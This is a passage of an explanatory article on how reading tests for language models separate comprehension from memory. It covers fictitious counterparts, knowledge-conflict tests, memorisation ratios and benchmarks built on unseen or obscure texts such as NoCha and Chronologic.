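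| GPT-OSS 20B | 90.75% | 87.65% | 1.34 | −7.0 | 2.18% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 89.08% | 86.34% | 1.25 | −6.5 | 2.33% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.25% | 85.91% | 1.11 | −6.5 | 1.10% |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.92% | 75.61% | 1.28 | −8.1 | 0.98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.25% | 76.88% | 1.06 | −6.6 | 3.19% |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 69.25% | 66.42% | 1.09 | −7.8 | 2.53% |

The error ratio is highest for Claude mostly because Claude makes few errors to begin with. A three-point drop in accuracy nearly doubles the errors of a model that was wrong 4% of the time, but adds only a tenth to the errors of one that was wrong 30% of the time. The ratio therefore does not show that Claude relies on memory more than Llama does.

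Average accuracy also doesn't show changes in both directions. Claude was wrong about the counterpart in 5.51% of the pairs where it was right about the real document, and wrong about the real document in 2.07% of the pairs where it was right about the counterpart. Across 12,000 pairs, switching to the counterpart therefore lost roughly 630 correct answers and gained 230. Some of these changes are probably noise, since almost any rewording of a question changes a few answers.

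The overall averages understate the effect on the questions where memory should matter most. All nine models lost 6.5 to 8.1 points on reasoning questions with variant answers, and every loss was statistically significant. Claude gave 325 wrong answers in 3,000 attempts, an error rate of 10.8%, compared with about 3.0% on the real documents, so the error ratio for these questions alone is about 3.6. Every model lost more on inference questions (7.4 to 15.7 points) than on arithmetic.

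### A large loss with little copying

If models were reciting stored answers, their mistakes on the counterparts should often match the real answers. The shortcut rates are only 1.0% to 3.2%, and Tighidet and colleagues conclude that copying remembered answers is not the main cause of the errors.

The researchers calculated a rate for each question and then averaged across questions, counting a question with no errors as zero, so these rates are not the proportion of all errors that match the real answer. Claude's average of 2.01% over 300 questions means that the separate rates add up to about 6. If six questions each produced one error and all six matched the real answers, then 6 of the 325 errors were copies, or about 2%. If Claude got all ten counterparts of six questions wrong and every answer matched, then 60 were copies, or about 18%. The same calculation gives lower maximums for the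 other eight models. Even at 18%, copying would leave most of Claude's errors unexplained, so the conclusion still holds, but by a smaller margin than the published rate suggests.

Unfamiliar names might also have prevented copying by removing the cue for the stored answer. To test this, Tighidet and colleagues kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. The shortcut rate rose in all four models they tried, but only by 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points, to between 1.95% and 3.22%.

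One of the published counterparts shows how recall could lead to a wrong answer that differs from the original one. In it, the country of Velanthor was liberated in 1938, a short-lived commonwealth dissolved during a war, and Tarvien Molquesp formed the current system of government in 1949. Asked how many years passed between the liberation and the new system, OLMo 3 7B Instruct answered 9 instead of 11. The original is recognisably about France, which was liberated in 1944 and where Charles de Gaulle founded the Fifth Republic in 1958. The original answer is 14, and only that answer would count as a shortcut. A model that took 1938 from the text and 1958 from memory would answer 20, and the shortcut rate would miss this error even though it came partly from recall.

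Recall could also raise the scores on real documents without causing any errors on the counterparts. Suppose a model reads a document correctly with probability *r*, and when it misreads, it remembers the right answer with probability *m*. Then

accuracy on real documents = *r* + (1 − *r*)*m*

and accuracy on the counterparts is simply *r*. Claude's figures for reasoning questions with variant answers are .970 and .892, which give *m* = .078/.108 = .72. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same calculation gives .22. On this account, the errors on the counterparts are ordinary misreadings, which there is no reason to expect to match the real answers. A low shortcut rate shows that memory rarely overrides the text. It does not show that memory never fills in when reading fails.

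A no-passage test could check this account. If Claude answered far fewer than 72% of the same questions without the documents, recall of complete answers could not explain the whole loss. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) built a comparison of this kind into an earlier paired test, *SynthWorlds*. They generated thousands of linked documents from a database of facts, in one version with real names and another with invented names. One question asks who gave his name to the city where the actor Ryan Reynolds was born. The answer is George Vancouver in the real-name version and Altheon Metronis in the invented one. They measured the knowledge advantage gap, which is accuracy with real names minus accuracy with invented names, both with and without the documents. The documents narrowed the gap but did not close it.

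The test by Gu and colleagues measures something slightly different from what MemoReason measures. A language model first wrote their documents with invented names and then restored the real ones, so even the version with real names is a new text about familiar facts. The test can show the benefit of knowing about Vancouver, but not the benefit of having seen a particular article before.

### More reasoning does not close the gap

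A model that reasons for longer might rely more on the document. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B has three settings for how much it reasons before answering.

| Reasoning effort | Real documents | Counterparts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90.75% | 87.65% | 3.10 |
| Medium | 94.25% | 89.90% | 4.35 |
| High | 92.67% | 88.31% | 4.36 |

Medium effort improved both scores, and high effort lowered them again. The difference between the scores appeared to grow, but the change was not statistically significant. Tighidet and colleagues also compared two versions of OLMo 3 7B, one of them trained to reason step by step. That version scored 15.00 points higher on reasoning questions about real documents and 12.62 points higher on the counterparts. Reasoning therefore helped with both kinds of text, but slightly more with the familiar kind. A longer chain of reasoning gives a model more chances to check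 the text and to recall what it learned in training.

### Harder to remember, or harder to read?

The calculation of *m* assumes that, apart from the help of memory, a counterpart is exactly as easy to read as the original, but it may not be. The names in MemoReason are deliberately unlike real ones. The instructions for inventing them reject Henrik and Margaux as too ordinary, which leaves names like Tarvien Molquesp. A model normally has to break up such a name into several tokens that it has never seen together, so it may lose track of who did what. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026), a study of programs that find names in text, reports signs that a program relied on memorised names of organisations, but gives a similar warning that a replacement can fit its sentence badly.

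If strange names simply made the documents harder to follow, accuracy should also fall on the invariant questions, whose answers stay the same. It did, but by less. Across the nine models, the average loss on reasoning questions was about 2.1 points with invariant answers and 7.2 with variant ones, and only three models had a significant loss on the invariant questions. Difficulty with names is therefore unlikely to explain the whole loss, unless the invariant questions need less tracking of names. They might, since their answers don't depend on any of the replaced details. Recall can also still help on these questions, because if a model recognizes the original text, the answer it recalls will still be right.

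Tighidet and colleagues tested the effects of changing names and changing numbers separately on three models, using all 400 invariant questions. OLMo 3 7B Instruct lost 3.8 points when only the names changed and a negligible 0.6 when only the numbers and dates did. Qwen3.5 35B lost 4.5 points when only the numbers and dates changed and an insignificant 1.7 when only the names did. Unfamiliar names can't have caused Qwen's larger loss, because the documents with changed numbers and dates kept the real names. OLMo 3 7B Think had no significant loss from either change.

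Another check gives the memory explanation less support. If familiarity drives the effect, changing the names should hurt performance most on documents whose names appear most often in the training data. The researchers counted the names in the training data of OLMo 3 7B Think and found no clear relationship. The correlation was −.10 (95% confidence interval −.25 to .03), opposite in direction to the prediction. This result is not decisive, because all 100 subjects are famous and the documents may not differ enough in familiarity to show a trend. The frequency of a name is also only a rough guide to what a model has learned about it.

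Randomness in the models' answers doesn't explain the loss either. The researchers repeated the test on OLMo 3 7B Instruct and Qwen3.5 27B, allowing more variation in the choice of each word, and the differences barely changed. Faulty questions are harder to rule out. One audit found subtle problems in 15 questions, about 1.4% of those in the test at the time, and the researchers corrected them before release. But the overall loss is about three points, so even a few undetected faults that affect only the counterparts would matter.

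Replacing the names in documents that the model has never seen would address the problem more directly. The model can't recall these texts, so any loss of accuracy must come from the replacement itself. If accuracy fell by 8 points on famous documents and by 3 on unseen ones, about 5 points of the loss could come from familiarity. Ordinary but obscure names, such as Andrew Sallow, would also help, because they are as easy to read as real ones but aren't linked to stored facts. People who don't know the originals could check whether the counterparts are harder for human readers, as in the study of television scripts but with many more participants.

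Even when performance drops only because knowledge is missing, that knowledge is not all memory of the text. If a counterpart of *Moby-Dick* moves the harbour from Nantucket to an invented island, readers also can no longer use their general knowledge about Nantucket. This may be one reason why performance dropped most on inference questions in MemoReason.

### Disguises that do not work

A counterpart can also remain recognisable. The account of Velanthor has new names and dates, but the sequence of a liberation, a short-lived republic, a colonial-era war and a new constitution still points to France. Novels are even harder to disguise. A one-legged captain hunting a white whale is recognisable whatever his name is, and changing the leg and the whale would make it a different story. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to keep facts out of a model by removing names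 from its training data. It acknowledges that some people and places can still be identified from descriptions alone, and the software missed 10% to 13% of the names.

A model that recognises the original can still use what it knows about the plot, so its score on the counterpart will overstate comprehension and the paired difference will understate recall. Strange names make the score too low and the difference too large. Without further checks, the difference is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much recall contributed. An evaluator can at least test the disguise by asking the model to name the original. The experiment with translated novels showed that a model may identify a book even when it can't supply a missing name.

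Replacing only some of the names and numbers may also make a text harder than replacing all of them. Tighidet and colleagues replaced between 10% and 90% of them, chosen at random. Claude's accuracy fell from 95.67% with nothing replaced to 91.88% with 80% replaced, then rose to 92.30% with everything replaced. Five of the six other models tested this way also did worst with between 50% and 80% replaced, and Claude and these five recovered by 0.42 to 0.87 points. The remaining model, OLMo 3 7B Instruct, hardly recovered at all. Any one of these recoveries is small enough to be due to chance. The researchers suggest that a partly altered document is harder than a fully invented one because it makes false statements about real people and places, which conflict with the model's knowledge. If so, careless replacement that leaves some real names, as in the television scripts where only the main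 characters got new ones, can lower a score by creating conflicts as well as by removing familiar cues.

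## Making the text contradict what the model knows

A conflict test changes a fact in the text but keeps the names, so a model relying on memory answers differently from one relying on the text. A fictitious counterpart instead removes the names linked to what the model remembers.

### How a conflict test works

The evaluator first asks a question without the passage and records the model's answer. For "What creature took Ahab's leg?", this would probably be "a white whale". The evaluator then edits the passage from *Moby-Dick* so that a giant squid took the leg, and asks again with the edited passage in the prompt. The evaluator classifies "a giant squid" as following the text, "a white whale" as following memory, and any other answer, such as "a shark", as neither.

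If a model answers "a white whale" when given the edited extract, the error is informative because the answer most likely came from the model's memory, as with the fictitious counterparts.

The first step matters because a model can't recall a fact it never learned. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) found that small models almost never gave a book's real author when the text named someone else. But many of these models couldn't name any of the real authors without the text either.

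A common summary of the results is the memorisation ratio:

memorisation ratio = memory answers / (memory answers + text answers)

If a model gives 15 memory answers, 60 text answers and 25 others, the ratio is 15/75, or 20%. A model with 5 memory answers, 20 text answers and 75 others also gets 20%, though it follows the text a third as often. The ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the three counts.

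### From stubborn models to compliant ones

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues introduced this ratio in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021). Their software replaced the answer to a question, wherever it appeared in a passage, with another name, date or number. In one edited passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917, but the model still gave Germany as the answer.

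Most of their experiments used T5, a Google model, which they trained to answer questions from passages. They counted only questions that it had answered correctly with the original passage. After the edit, a version trained on general questions rarely gave the new answer more than half the time, and it gave the old one up to 20% of the time. A version trained on news questions gave the old answer up to 75% of the time. On questions like those in training, the memorisation ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest models to at least 50% for the largest.

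Longpre and colleagues also examined 40 answers from the third group. Nineteen appeared nowhere in the passage. For example, the model translated "El Pollo Loco" as "the oiled bird", where the original passage had "The Crazy Chicken" and the edited one had "Chile". Another eight were versions of the old or new answer that the strict scoring had missed, such as "the astros" for the Houston Astros.

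Two years later, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*. They checked each model's memory more carefully. They asked for an answer and an explanation without any passage, then showed the model its own explanation and dropped the question if the model changed its answer. For the remaining questions, ChatGPT wrote a new passage supporting a different answer. When two such passages were the only evidence, ChatGPT's memorisation ratio was 3.7% and GPT-4's was 8.9%. When one passage supported the remembered answer and one supported the new answer, the ratios rose to 43.0% and 65.4%.

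### How the conditions change the result

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that such studies disagree because they put models in different situations. He tested this on five models with 450 factual questions, mostly about creative works. The "document" was a single sentence giving a different answer, such as the wrong director for a film.

In one condition, the model saw the document and the question together. In another, it answered from memory first, then read that a new source disagreed and answered again. A third experiment used 100 of the questions and told the model which source to trust. The table shows how often each model followed the document. Obscure facts are those about the third of subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, and famous facts are those about the third with the most.

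| Model | Document alone, obscure facts | Document alone, famous facts | After answering first, obscure facts | After answering first, famous facts | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
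| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

When told to use only the document, all five models did so almost every time. Changing the instruction made more difference than any other change in the study.

The figures for models that answered first reflect more than memory, because the earlier answer was still in the conversation and the models could stick to it just to be consistent. DeepSeek followed the document less often in this condition than when told to rely on its own knowledge, which suggests that the earlier answer had an effect of its own. DeepSeek also gave neither answer about a quarter of the time. However, models gave up obscure facts more readily than famous ones, a pattern that consistency alone doesn't explain and that points to memory.

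Jeripity Venkata also kept questions that the models had first answered wrongly. Without a document, the models were right only 40% to 62% of the time, so many documents contradicted a guess rather than something the model knew. This mattered most for Llama. When the prompt reminded Llama of its earlier answer, it followed the document 83% of the time if that answer had been wrong and 57% if it had been right.

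Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 freely available models with up to 32 billion parameters. In a typical prompt, they stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. On average, the models gave the remembered answer for 30% of questions about capitals, 58% about official languages and 7% about company headquarters. Larger models tended to rely on memory more.

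The wording of the prompt could reverse the result. With the usual question-and-answer format, Qwen3-14B never preferred the real capital to the false one. When the prompt instead ended "Of course, the capital of Poland is", with the country varying across prompts, it preferred the real capital 95% of the time. "Of course" may have made the prompt look like a statement of common knowledge. The rate at which a model follows the text under one prompt therefore can't be treated as a stable trait of the model.

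### Why models follow fluent edits more often

Replacing a single name leaves details that fit the old answer. In an example from Xie and colleagues, London, "USA's capital, has the Washington Monument". ChatGPT still answered Washington, D.C. A passage written from scratch to support London would leave out the monument or move it.

An answer that seems to come from memory may also come partly from reading. Someone who notices the monument has reason to think that "London" is a mistake. Xie and colleagues suggest that larger models stick to memory more after crude edits because they are better at noticing such contradictions. If so, part of the increase in memory answers with model size in the 2021 study may reflect better reading. People had some trouble with the edits too. When Longpre and colleagues checked a sample by hand, the human choice matched the expected answer in 82% of the edited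 passages and 91% of the originals. The dip in MemoReason when only some of the names and numbers were replaced may have a similar cause.

The best evidence that fluency matters comes from Xie and colleagues, who tried both kinds of edit on the same models. Most models answered from memory after a name swap but followed the freshly written passages. Jeripity Venkata also attributes the difference between the 2021 and 2023 studies to fluency, but he did not vary it in his own experiments. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B preferred the passage's answer for 88% of questions with swapped names and 98% with generated passages, but the questions came from different collections, so the comparison is only suggestive.

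Fluent passages may also work because they repeat and support the false claim. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the one-sentence claim with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens, all 31 models followed the text more often, by a median of 19 percentage points (range 1 to 57). In a separate test on one family of models, stating the false capital twice was enough to raise the rate of following the text to between 85% and 97%. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, likewise found that repeating a contradictory passage could work as well as adding an explanation of why the passage was right.

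Passage length alone poorly explains how often models follow a false claim. Adding a paragraph about plant cells between the claim and the question raised one model's rate of following the claim from 29% to 93% but lowered another's by 39 percentage points. To measure the effect of fluency alone, an evaluator would need to compare passages that are equally long and state the false answer equally often.

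### Repeating a fact without using it

A model can follow an edited text without understanding it. Fouilhé and colleagues changed their prompt to state that the capital was *not* the false city, then asked for the capital as before. The smallest model they tried this on, with 160 million parameters, still chose the false city about as often, apparently because it was copying the city in the prompt. The 12-billion-parameter model from the same family chose the false city 42 points less often after the change.

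Sun and colleagues compared copying with inference more directly. They identified each model's beliefs, then gave it passages that agreed with a belief, plausibly contradicted it or absurdly contradicted it. One absurd passage attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a witch's dance party. When the models only had to copy out the sentence containing the answer, contradictions barely affected them. When they had to answer questions that usually required paraphrase or inference, all of them did worse with contradictory passages, even though they had been told to use only the passage. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with passages that agreed with its beliefs.

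This helps explain why the models in the three-regime study could follow the document almost perfectly when told to. Their document was one sentence containing the answer, so they only had to copy it. But some of the 31-point loss may come from faulty questions, because a language model wrote the absurd passages. Absurd passages may also be harder to draw conclusions from, regardless of what the reader remembers.

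Follow-up questions test comprehension better than asking the model to repeat a claim. In *Shaping the Document, Not the Model*, Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026) use a passage stating that the BBC developed macOS, the operating system on Apple's computers. A model can name the developer by copying "BBC" from the passage, but to say which country the developer is based in, it has to combine the false claim with its own knowledge that the BBC is British.

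Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, studied this combination. They describe two ways models fail: context-ignoring, where the model answers as if the new premise were absent, and context-overfitting, where it follows the premise even when the premise has no bearing on the question. The table illustrates both with questions based on their examples.

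| Question | Right answer | If the model ignores the premise | If it repeats the place in the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? | Italy | France | Italy |
| If Paris were in Spain, what language would people speak there? | Spanish | French | Spain |
| If New York were in Canada, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? | France | France | Canada |

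A model can get the first question right by mere repetition and the third by ignoring the premise, so a test needs a mixture of questions to catch both failures.

Yamin and colleagues saw the effect of this when they trained small models from scratch on an artificial set of facts and then on questions of these three kinds. The models quickly learned to repeat the item in the premise, so they scored well on questions like the first. They never did well on questions like the third, although one in three training questions was of that kind.

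The researchers tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on yes-or-no questions about causes, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Both models scored at least 90% when the premise agreed with common knowledge and 60% to 75% when it added something new. Their scores fell to about 50% when the premise contradicted common knowledge. Training GPT-4o on 160 examples only slightly improved its score on the contradictory premises.

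Some of these questions are debatable. In one example, the premise is that excessive rain causes deserts to expand, and the question is whether excessive rain promotes the growth of cacti. A sensible reader could accept the premise and still hesitate, because more desert doesn't obviously mean more cacti. The prompt also invited the models to "extrapolate beyond the given context". The experiment shows that the two models handled such premises badly, but not how often they ignored the premise and how often they understood it but drew a different conclusion from it. Newer models may do better.

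Multi-step questions can avoid this problem if the text supplies every step. *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) used a language model to rewrite the passages for such questions, replacing every intermediate and final answer with an invented one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was told to use only the passages. Its answers matched the expected wording exactly 59.1% of the time with the original passages and 50.9% with the rewritten ones. Without passages it got none of the altered questions right, so the 50.9% can't come from recalled answers. The 8.2-point drop could reflect interference from memory or, as with MemoReason's counterparts, passages that were harder to follow.

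### Disbelief or failure to read?

When Ho and colleagues gave a Llama model the passage about macOS and the BBC, it replied, "I'm afraid that's a mistake", and named Apple as the developer. A conflict test would count this as an answer from memory. But the model had evidently taken in the passage's claim, since its reply contradicted that claim. A well-informed person who read the passage carefully might give the same reply.

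This is the main objection to the design. Suppose a model takes in the edited fact with probability *r* and, having done so, gives it as the answer with probability *t*. If it never gives the edited answer otherwise, then

rate of following the text = *r* × *t*

A model that gives the passage's answer 60% of the time may have missed the altered fact in the other 40% of passages, which would be a failure of comprehension. It could also have understood every passage and rejected what 40% of them said.

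The instruction has a large effect on *t*. Claude followed practically every document when told to use only the document, but 7.6% of the same documents when told to use its own knowledge. Its ability to read the sentence can't have changed that much, so nearly all of the difference must come from *t*. An evaluator who wants to measure comprehension should therefore ask what happens "according to this passage", and one who wants to know whether a model can resist misinformation should ask what is true.

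Without such an instruction, the test measures a mixture of reading, trust and the model's guess about what the user wants. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) presented claims with high or low authority and found that the same false claim can get different responses depending on who appears to be making it. Plausibility also matters. Some of the documents that Llama rejected in the three-regime study were absurd, such as one naming an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American senator Rand Paul.

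Rejecting absurd claims can even be a sign of comprehension. Sun and colleagues also told models to answer from their own knowledge and ignore the passage. GPT-5.2 was right 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with its knowledge, 71.8% when the passage absurdly contradicted it and only 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. The model must have processed what the passages meant, because it responded so differently to the two kinds of contradiction. The result also shows that an instruction doesn't always control which source a model uses.

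An evaluator can separate reading from belief by asking the model both what the passage claims and what is actually true. Sun and colleagues included a task of this kind. The answer "the BBC, according to the passage, but really Apple" shows that the model read the claim. An answer of only "Apple" leaves open whether it did.

Disbelief can also distort the scoring. Ho and colleagues point out that models often mention the false answer to reject it, so a program that only searches for that answer, as Jeripity Venkata's did, will count some rejections as agreement. Having another model read the full answers avoids that mistake but can introduce another. In a check of 50 answers by Sun and colleagues, GPT-4o agreed with human scorers less than they agreed with each other (.79 against .90, where 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-4o marked down one answer that faithfully repeated a passage's advice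 to put motor oil on a sore tooth, because the advice was dangerous.

A model that follows edited texts may still get help from memory on the originals, even if the instruction is clear and the scoring is good. MemoReason's low shortcut rates didn't rule out such help either. A conflict test measures which one the model follows when the text and its memory disagree, but the two seldom disagree in an ordinary reading test on a familiar text.

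Comparing answers before and after an edit can still reveal changes that don't show up in ordinary scores. In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked questions about scientific papers before and after editing the fact that determined the answer. They updated every related mention and checked the edited papers by hand, so few leftover details should have pointed to the old answer. A reader is also less likely to disbelieve these edits, having little reason to doubt a paper's account of its own experiment.

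They used these pairs to study a form of training in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, writes answers and learns from a larger model's assessment of them. Training raised its accuracy on the original papers from 49.0% to 52.4% but lowered its accuracy on the edited ones from 44.5% to 39.2%. A test on the original papers alone would have shown only the 3.4-point improvement. Among the questions the model got right on the original papers, the share where it kept the old answer after the edit rose from 20.1% to 35.8%, or from about 10% to 19% of all questions. The increase was largest, at about 20 points, where the untrained model had most strongly preferred the original answer without seeing the paper, and only about 5 points where that preference was weakest.

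## Using texts the model has never seen

If a model has never seen a text, memory of that text can neither help nor interfere. An evaluator who finds or writes such a text doesn't need to disguise names or change facts, but it is hard to be sure that the text is new.

People who write tests for humans have a milder version of this problem. *How efficient is translation in language testing?* (Bermúdez-Margaretto and Brysbaert, 2025) describes a reading test that Vermeiren and colleagues made for university students. It has 14 texts of about 150 words, each followed by three multiple-choice questions. The texts resemble Wikipedia entries on subjects such as the Amazon rainforest and sleep, but the writers chose little-known facts so that students could not answer from general knowledge. A model trained on Wikipedia may still know those facts, so evaluators of models have turned to four other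 sources.

| Source | Why the model should not know it | Main cost | How this can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books published after the model's training | The training data are older than the book | New books and new questions for each generation of models | Reviews, extracts or earlier books in a series are in the data |
| Texts kept private | Developers cannot collect them | Outsiders cannot check the test | Someone leaks the text, or sends it to a developer while testing |
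| Obscure old texts | Hardly anyone quotes or discusses them | Experts have to find them and write the questions | The training data include digitised libraries |
| Documents written for the test | They did not exist before | Writers' time, or repetitive text if a model writes them | The plots and style are familiar, or the documents get published |

### True and false claims about recent novels

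*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) introduced NoCha, the best-known test on new books. It covers 63 books published in 2023 and 2024, plus four classics. Twenty-three people who had already read some of the books wrote pairs of claims, one true and one false, about the same event or character. The model gets the whole book and one claim, and must judge whether the claim is true. It gets the other claim in a separate run and earns credit only if it labels both correctly, so guessing would earn 25%.

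One pair on NoCha's website is about the fantasy mystery *The Tainted Cup*. The true claim is that Nusis, despite her skills, can't work out what type of portal a certain key opens, and the false claim is that she can. She fails because the key is actually a cure for poisoning, so a reader has to connect the scene with a fact revealed elsewhere. In a sample of 121 pairs, 48% required reasoning over the whole book and only 12% could be settled from one or two sentences.

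These are the 2024 results for the six commercial models, all of which newer ones have since replaced.

| Model | Pairs right | True claims right | False claims right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 77.5% | 75.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 49.4% | 82.2% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48.1% | 59.7% | 83.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.0% | 55.3% | 83.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.2% | 57.2% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 34.2% | 51.7% | 78.1% |

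None of the five freely available models beat chance. Human readers of six of the books agreed with 148 of 152 labels, so they got at least 72 of 76 pairs right.

Scoring by pair made a large difference. GPT-4o labelled about 77% of single claims correctly, but the counts behind the table imply that it gave both claims the same label in 258 of 617 pairs, or 42%. Because one claim in each pair was true and the other false, scoring single claims gave it credit for one correct label in each of those pairs.

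Using an unseen book rules out recall as the source of a correct label, but the model may still have misread the book or guessed. Three of the researchers checked the explanations that models gave for correct labels on books the researchers had read. They found errors in 17% of Claude 3 Opus's explanations and 66% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's.

The method is fairly cheap because it uses people who have already read the books for their own reasons. Writing and checking the claims cost $3,330, or about $50 per book. Running the commercial models cost about $8,000 more, and two of the researchers each spent roughly 160 hours reviewing claims.

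A recent publication date also doesn't guarantee that a book's content is new to a model. Publishers send out advance copies, and reviews and extracts can appear online before the book does. New novels may also continue old ones. NoCha includes Colm Tóibín's *Long Island* (2024), a sequel to *Brooklyn* (2009), so a model whose training data covered *Brooklyn* would already have information about the main character and her marriage. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025), who propose an automated way to build fresh tests, point out that new material in general may contain knowledge that already existed.

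### When new books stop being new

Recent books are guaranteed to be unseen only by models trained before the books came out. A model trained in 2026 could have been trained on all 63 of the recent books, along with their reviews and fan sites. Karpinska and colleagues foresaw this and promised to keep adding new novels. They also withheld the claims about the recent books, partly for copyright reasons and partly so that developers could not train on them. Keeping the claims private prevents item contamination, but it doesn't prevent training on the novels, which anyone can buy.

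Yu, Chung and colleagues (2025) reported in *PRELUDE* that language models had "largely conquered" the public part of NoCha. That part consists of 63 pairs about the four classics: *Little Women*, *Anne of Green Gables*, *The Great Gatsby* and *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*. Models were familiar with those books from the start, so the result doesn't show whether the recent novels have also become familiar, as they were expected to over time.

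"Conquered" also overstates the scores. Without the books, GPT-4o labelled 80.2% of the claims correctly, compared with 50% for chance and 97% for people. That is accuracy on single claims, and it corresponds to between 60% and 79% of pairs, depending on how the errors are distributed. When Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4o 20 relevant excerpts from the book, its score fell to 73.8%, so it scored higher without reading any of the text. Recall of famous books probably explains much of that higher score, though some of the claims may be guessable.

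Suppose a current model scored 90% on the pairs about the 2023 and 2024 novels. It might have learned the plots in training, or it might read long books better than GPT-4o did. Both changes come with newer models and raise the score, so an evaluator can't tell from the rise alone how much each contributed. To separate them, the evaluator could give an old model and a new one the same two sets of novels, one from 2023–24 and one published after both models were trained.

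| | Novels from 2023–24 | Novels new to both models |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 56% | 54% |
| New model | 90% | 80% |

The new model scores 26 points higher on novels that neither model has seen, which must come from better reading or better guessing. It scores 34 points higher on the older novels, and the extra 8 points could come from familiarity. This assumes that greater ability would raise both scores equally, which becomes doubtful as scores approach 100%.

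Karpinska and colleagues' 2024 results allow a rough version of this comparison, because the models were more likely to have trained on the 2023 books than on the 2024 ones. GPT-4o scored 56.7% on the 2023 books and 53.5% on the 2024 books, and Gemini 1.5 Flash also did worse on the newer books. The other four models did better on the newer books. Familiarity therefore had no consistent effect, but nobody outside the companies knew which books were in the training data.

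Replacing the books every year is expensive and makes scores from different years hard to compare. *LastingBench* (2025) proposes repairing tests whose content has leaked instead of always building new ones, because an unmaintained test becomes obsolete and the work put into it is lost.

### What "not released" means

Private texts, such as unpublished manuscripts, company reports or letters, stay out of training data as long as they remain private. But outsiders then have to trust the evaluator that the questions are fair and the answers right. Testing a commercial model over the internet also puts the text's privacy at risk, because the evaluator has to send the text to the company that runs the model.

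Texts described as private may also be less private than they seem. NovelQA has 2,305 questions about 89 novels, according to *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025). *MEMENTO* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) says that over 30% of the books are not publicly released and are therefore unlikely to have been memorised. Karpinska and colleagues, however, say that the novels are publicly available online and are probably in the training data, along with articles and summaries about them.

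The two statements could both be nearly right if the unreleased books are published novels that NovelQA can't redistribute because they are under copyright. In that case the inference fails, because copyright doesn't guarantee that a model hasn't seen a book. The first Harry Potter book is also under copyright, and Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce nearly all of it. For this purpose, a book is private only if developers have had no way to obtain it.

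Zhang and colleagues tested models on NovelQA with whole novels in the prompt. The freely available model GLM-5.3 answered 71.9% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5.5 answered 67.0% of a sample of up to 100 questions correctly. These averages combine released and unreleased books. Separate scores for the two groups would give a first indication of whether the models are less familiar with the unreleased books.

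Evaluators can also ask the questions without supplying the book. *SagaScale* (2026), another test on full-length novels, does this. Karpinska and colleagues consider this check insufficient because a model may fail to produce a plot from memory but recognise it when given the text. They regard a newly published text as safer.

### Obscure texts from the past

Old books are free to use, and most have few readers. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930, including diaries, trial records, textbooks and books printed in Bombay and Tokyo. The researchers started with a random sample from a large digitised collection, rejected authors who are well known or often quoted online, and then searched for missing perspectives.

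Their test asks models to write and reason as someone from a given time and place would, so its scores don't measure comprehension of a supplied passage. The part useful for reading tests is the researchers' method of checking that the texts were unfamiliar. They used a form of name cloze, in which a model supplies a missing name, on 16 of the books. They chose 60 names that were fictional or too obscure to work out, and gave four models, including GPT-5.4, about 100 words around each. The models got none right in 240 attempts.

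Choosing unguessable names avoids a weakness of the original name-cloze study, in which a model could guess "Harry" from a mention of Quidditch. The result is strong evidence against word-for-word memory of these books as a group. It is less precise for any one model, because zero correct answers out of 60 is compatible with a true accuracy of up to about 5%.

Underwood and colleagues then made the task easier by offering several names to choose from. They checked whether models that did well on the names in a book also did better on the test questions drawn from that book. The correlation across 64 combinations of model and book was −.014, practically zero, though the sample is too small to rule out a weak relationship. Name cloze also doesn't detect knowledge of a book's content, as the experiment with translated novels showed. But hardly anyone has written study guides to these books,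 so models have had fewer chances to learn their contents from paraphrases.

A model is less likely to have seen an obscure text, but it still may have. Underwood and colleagues point out that the supply of English text that developers can freely train on peaks in this period, and conclude that "it is now too late to create a genuinely sequestered test set". They publish only a sample of their questions and suggest that researchers who train models on historical text leave out the test's books, though commercial developers have no obligation to do so.

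### Documents written for the test

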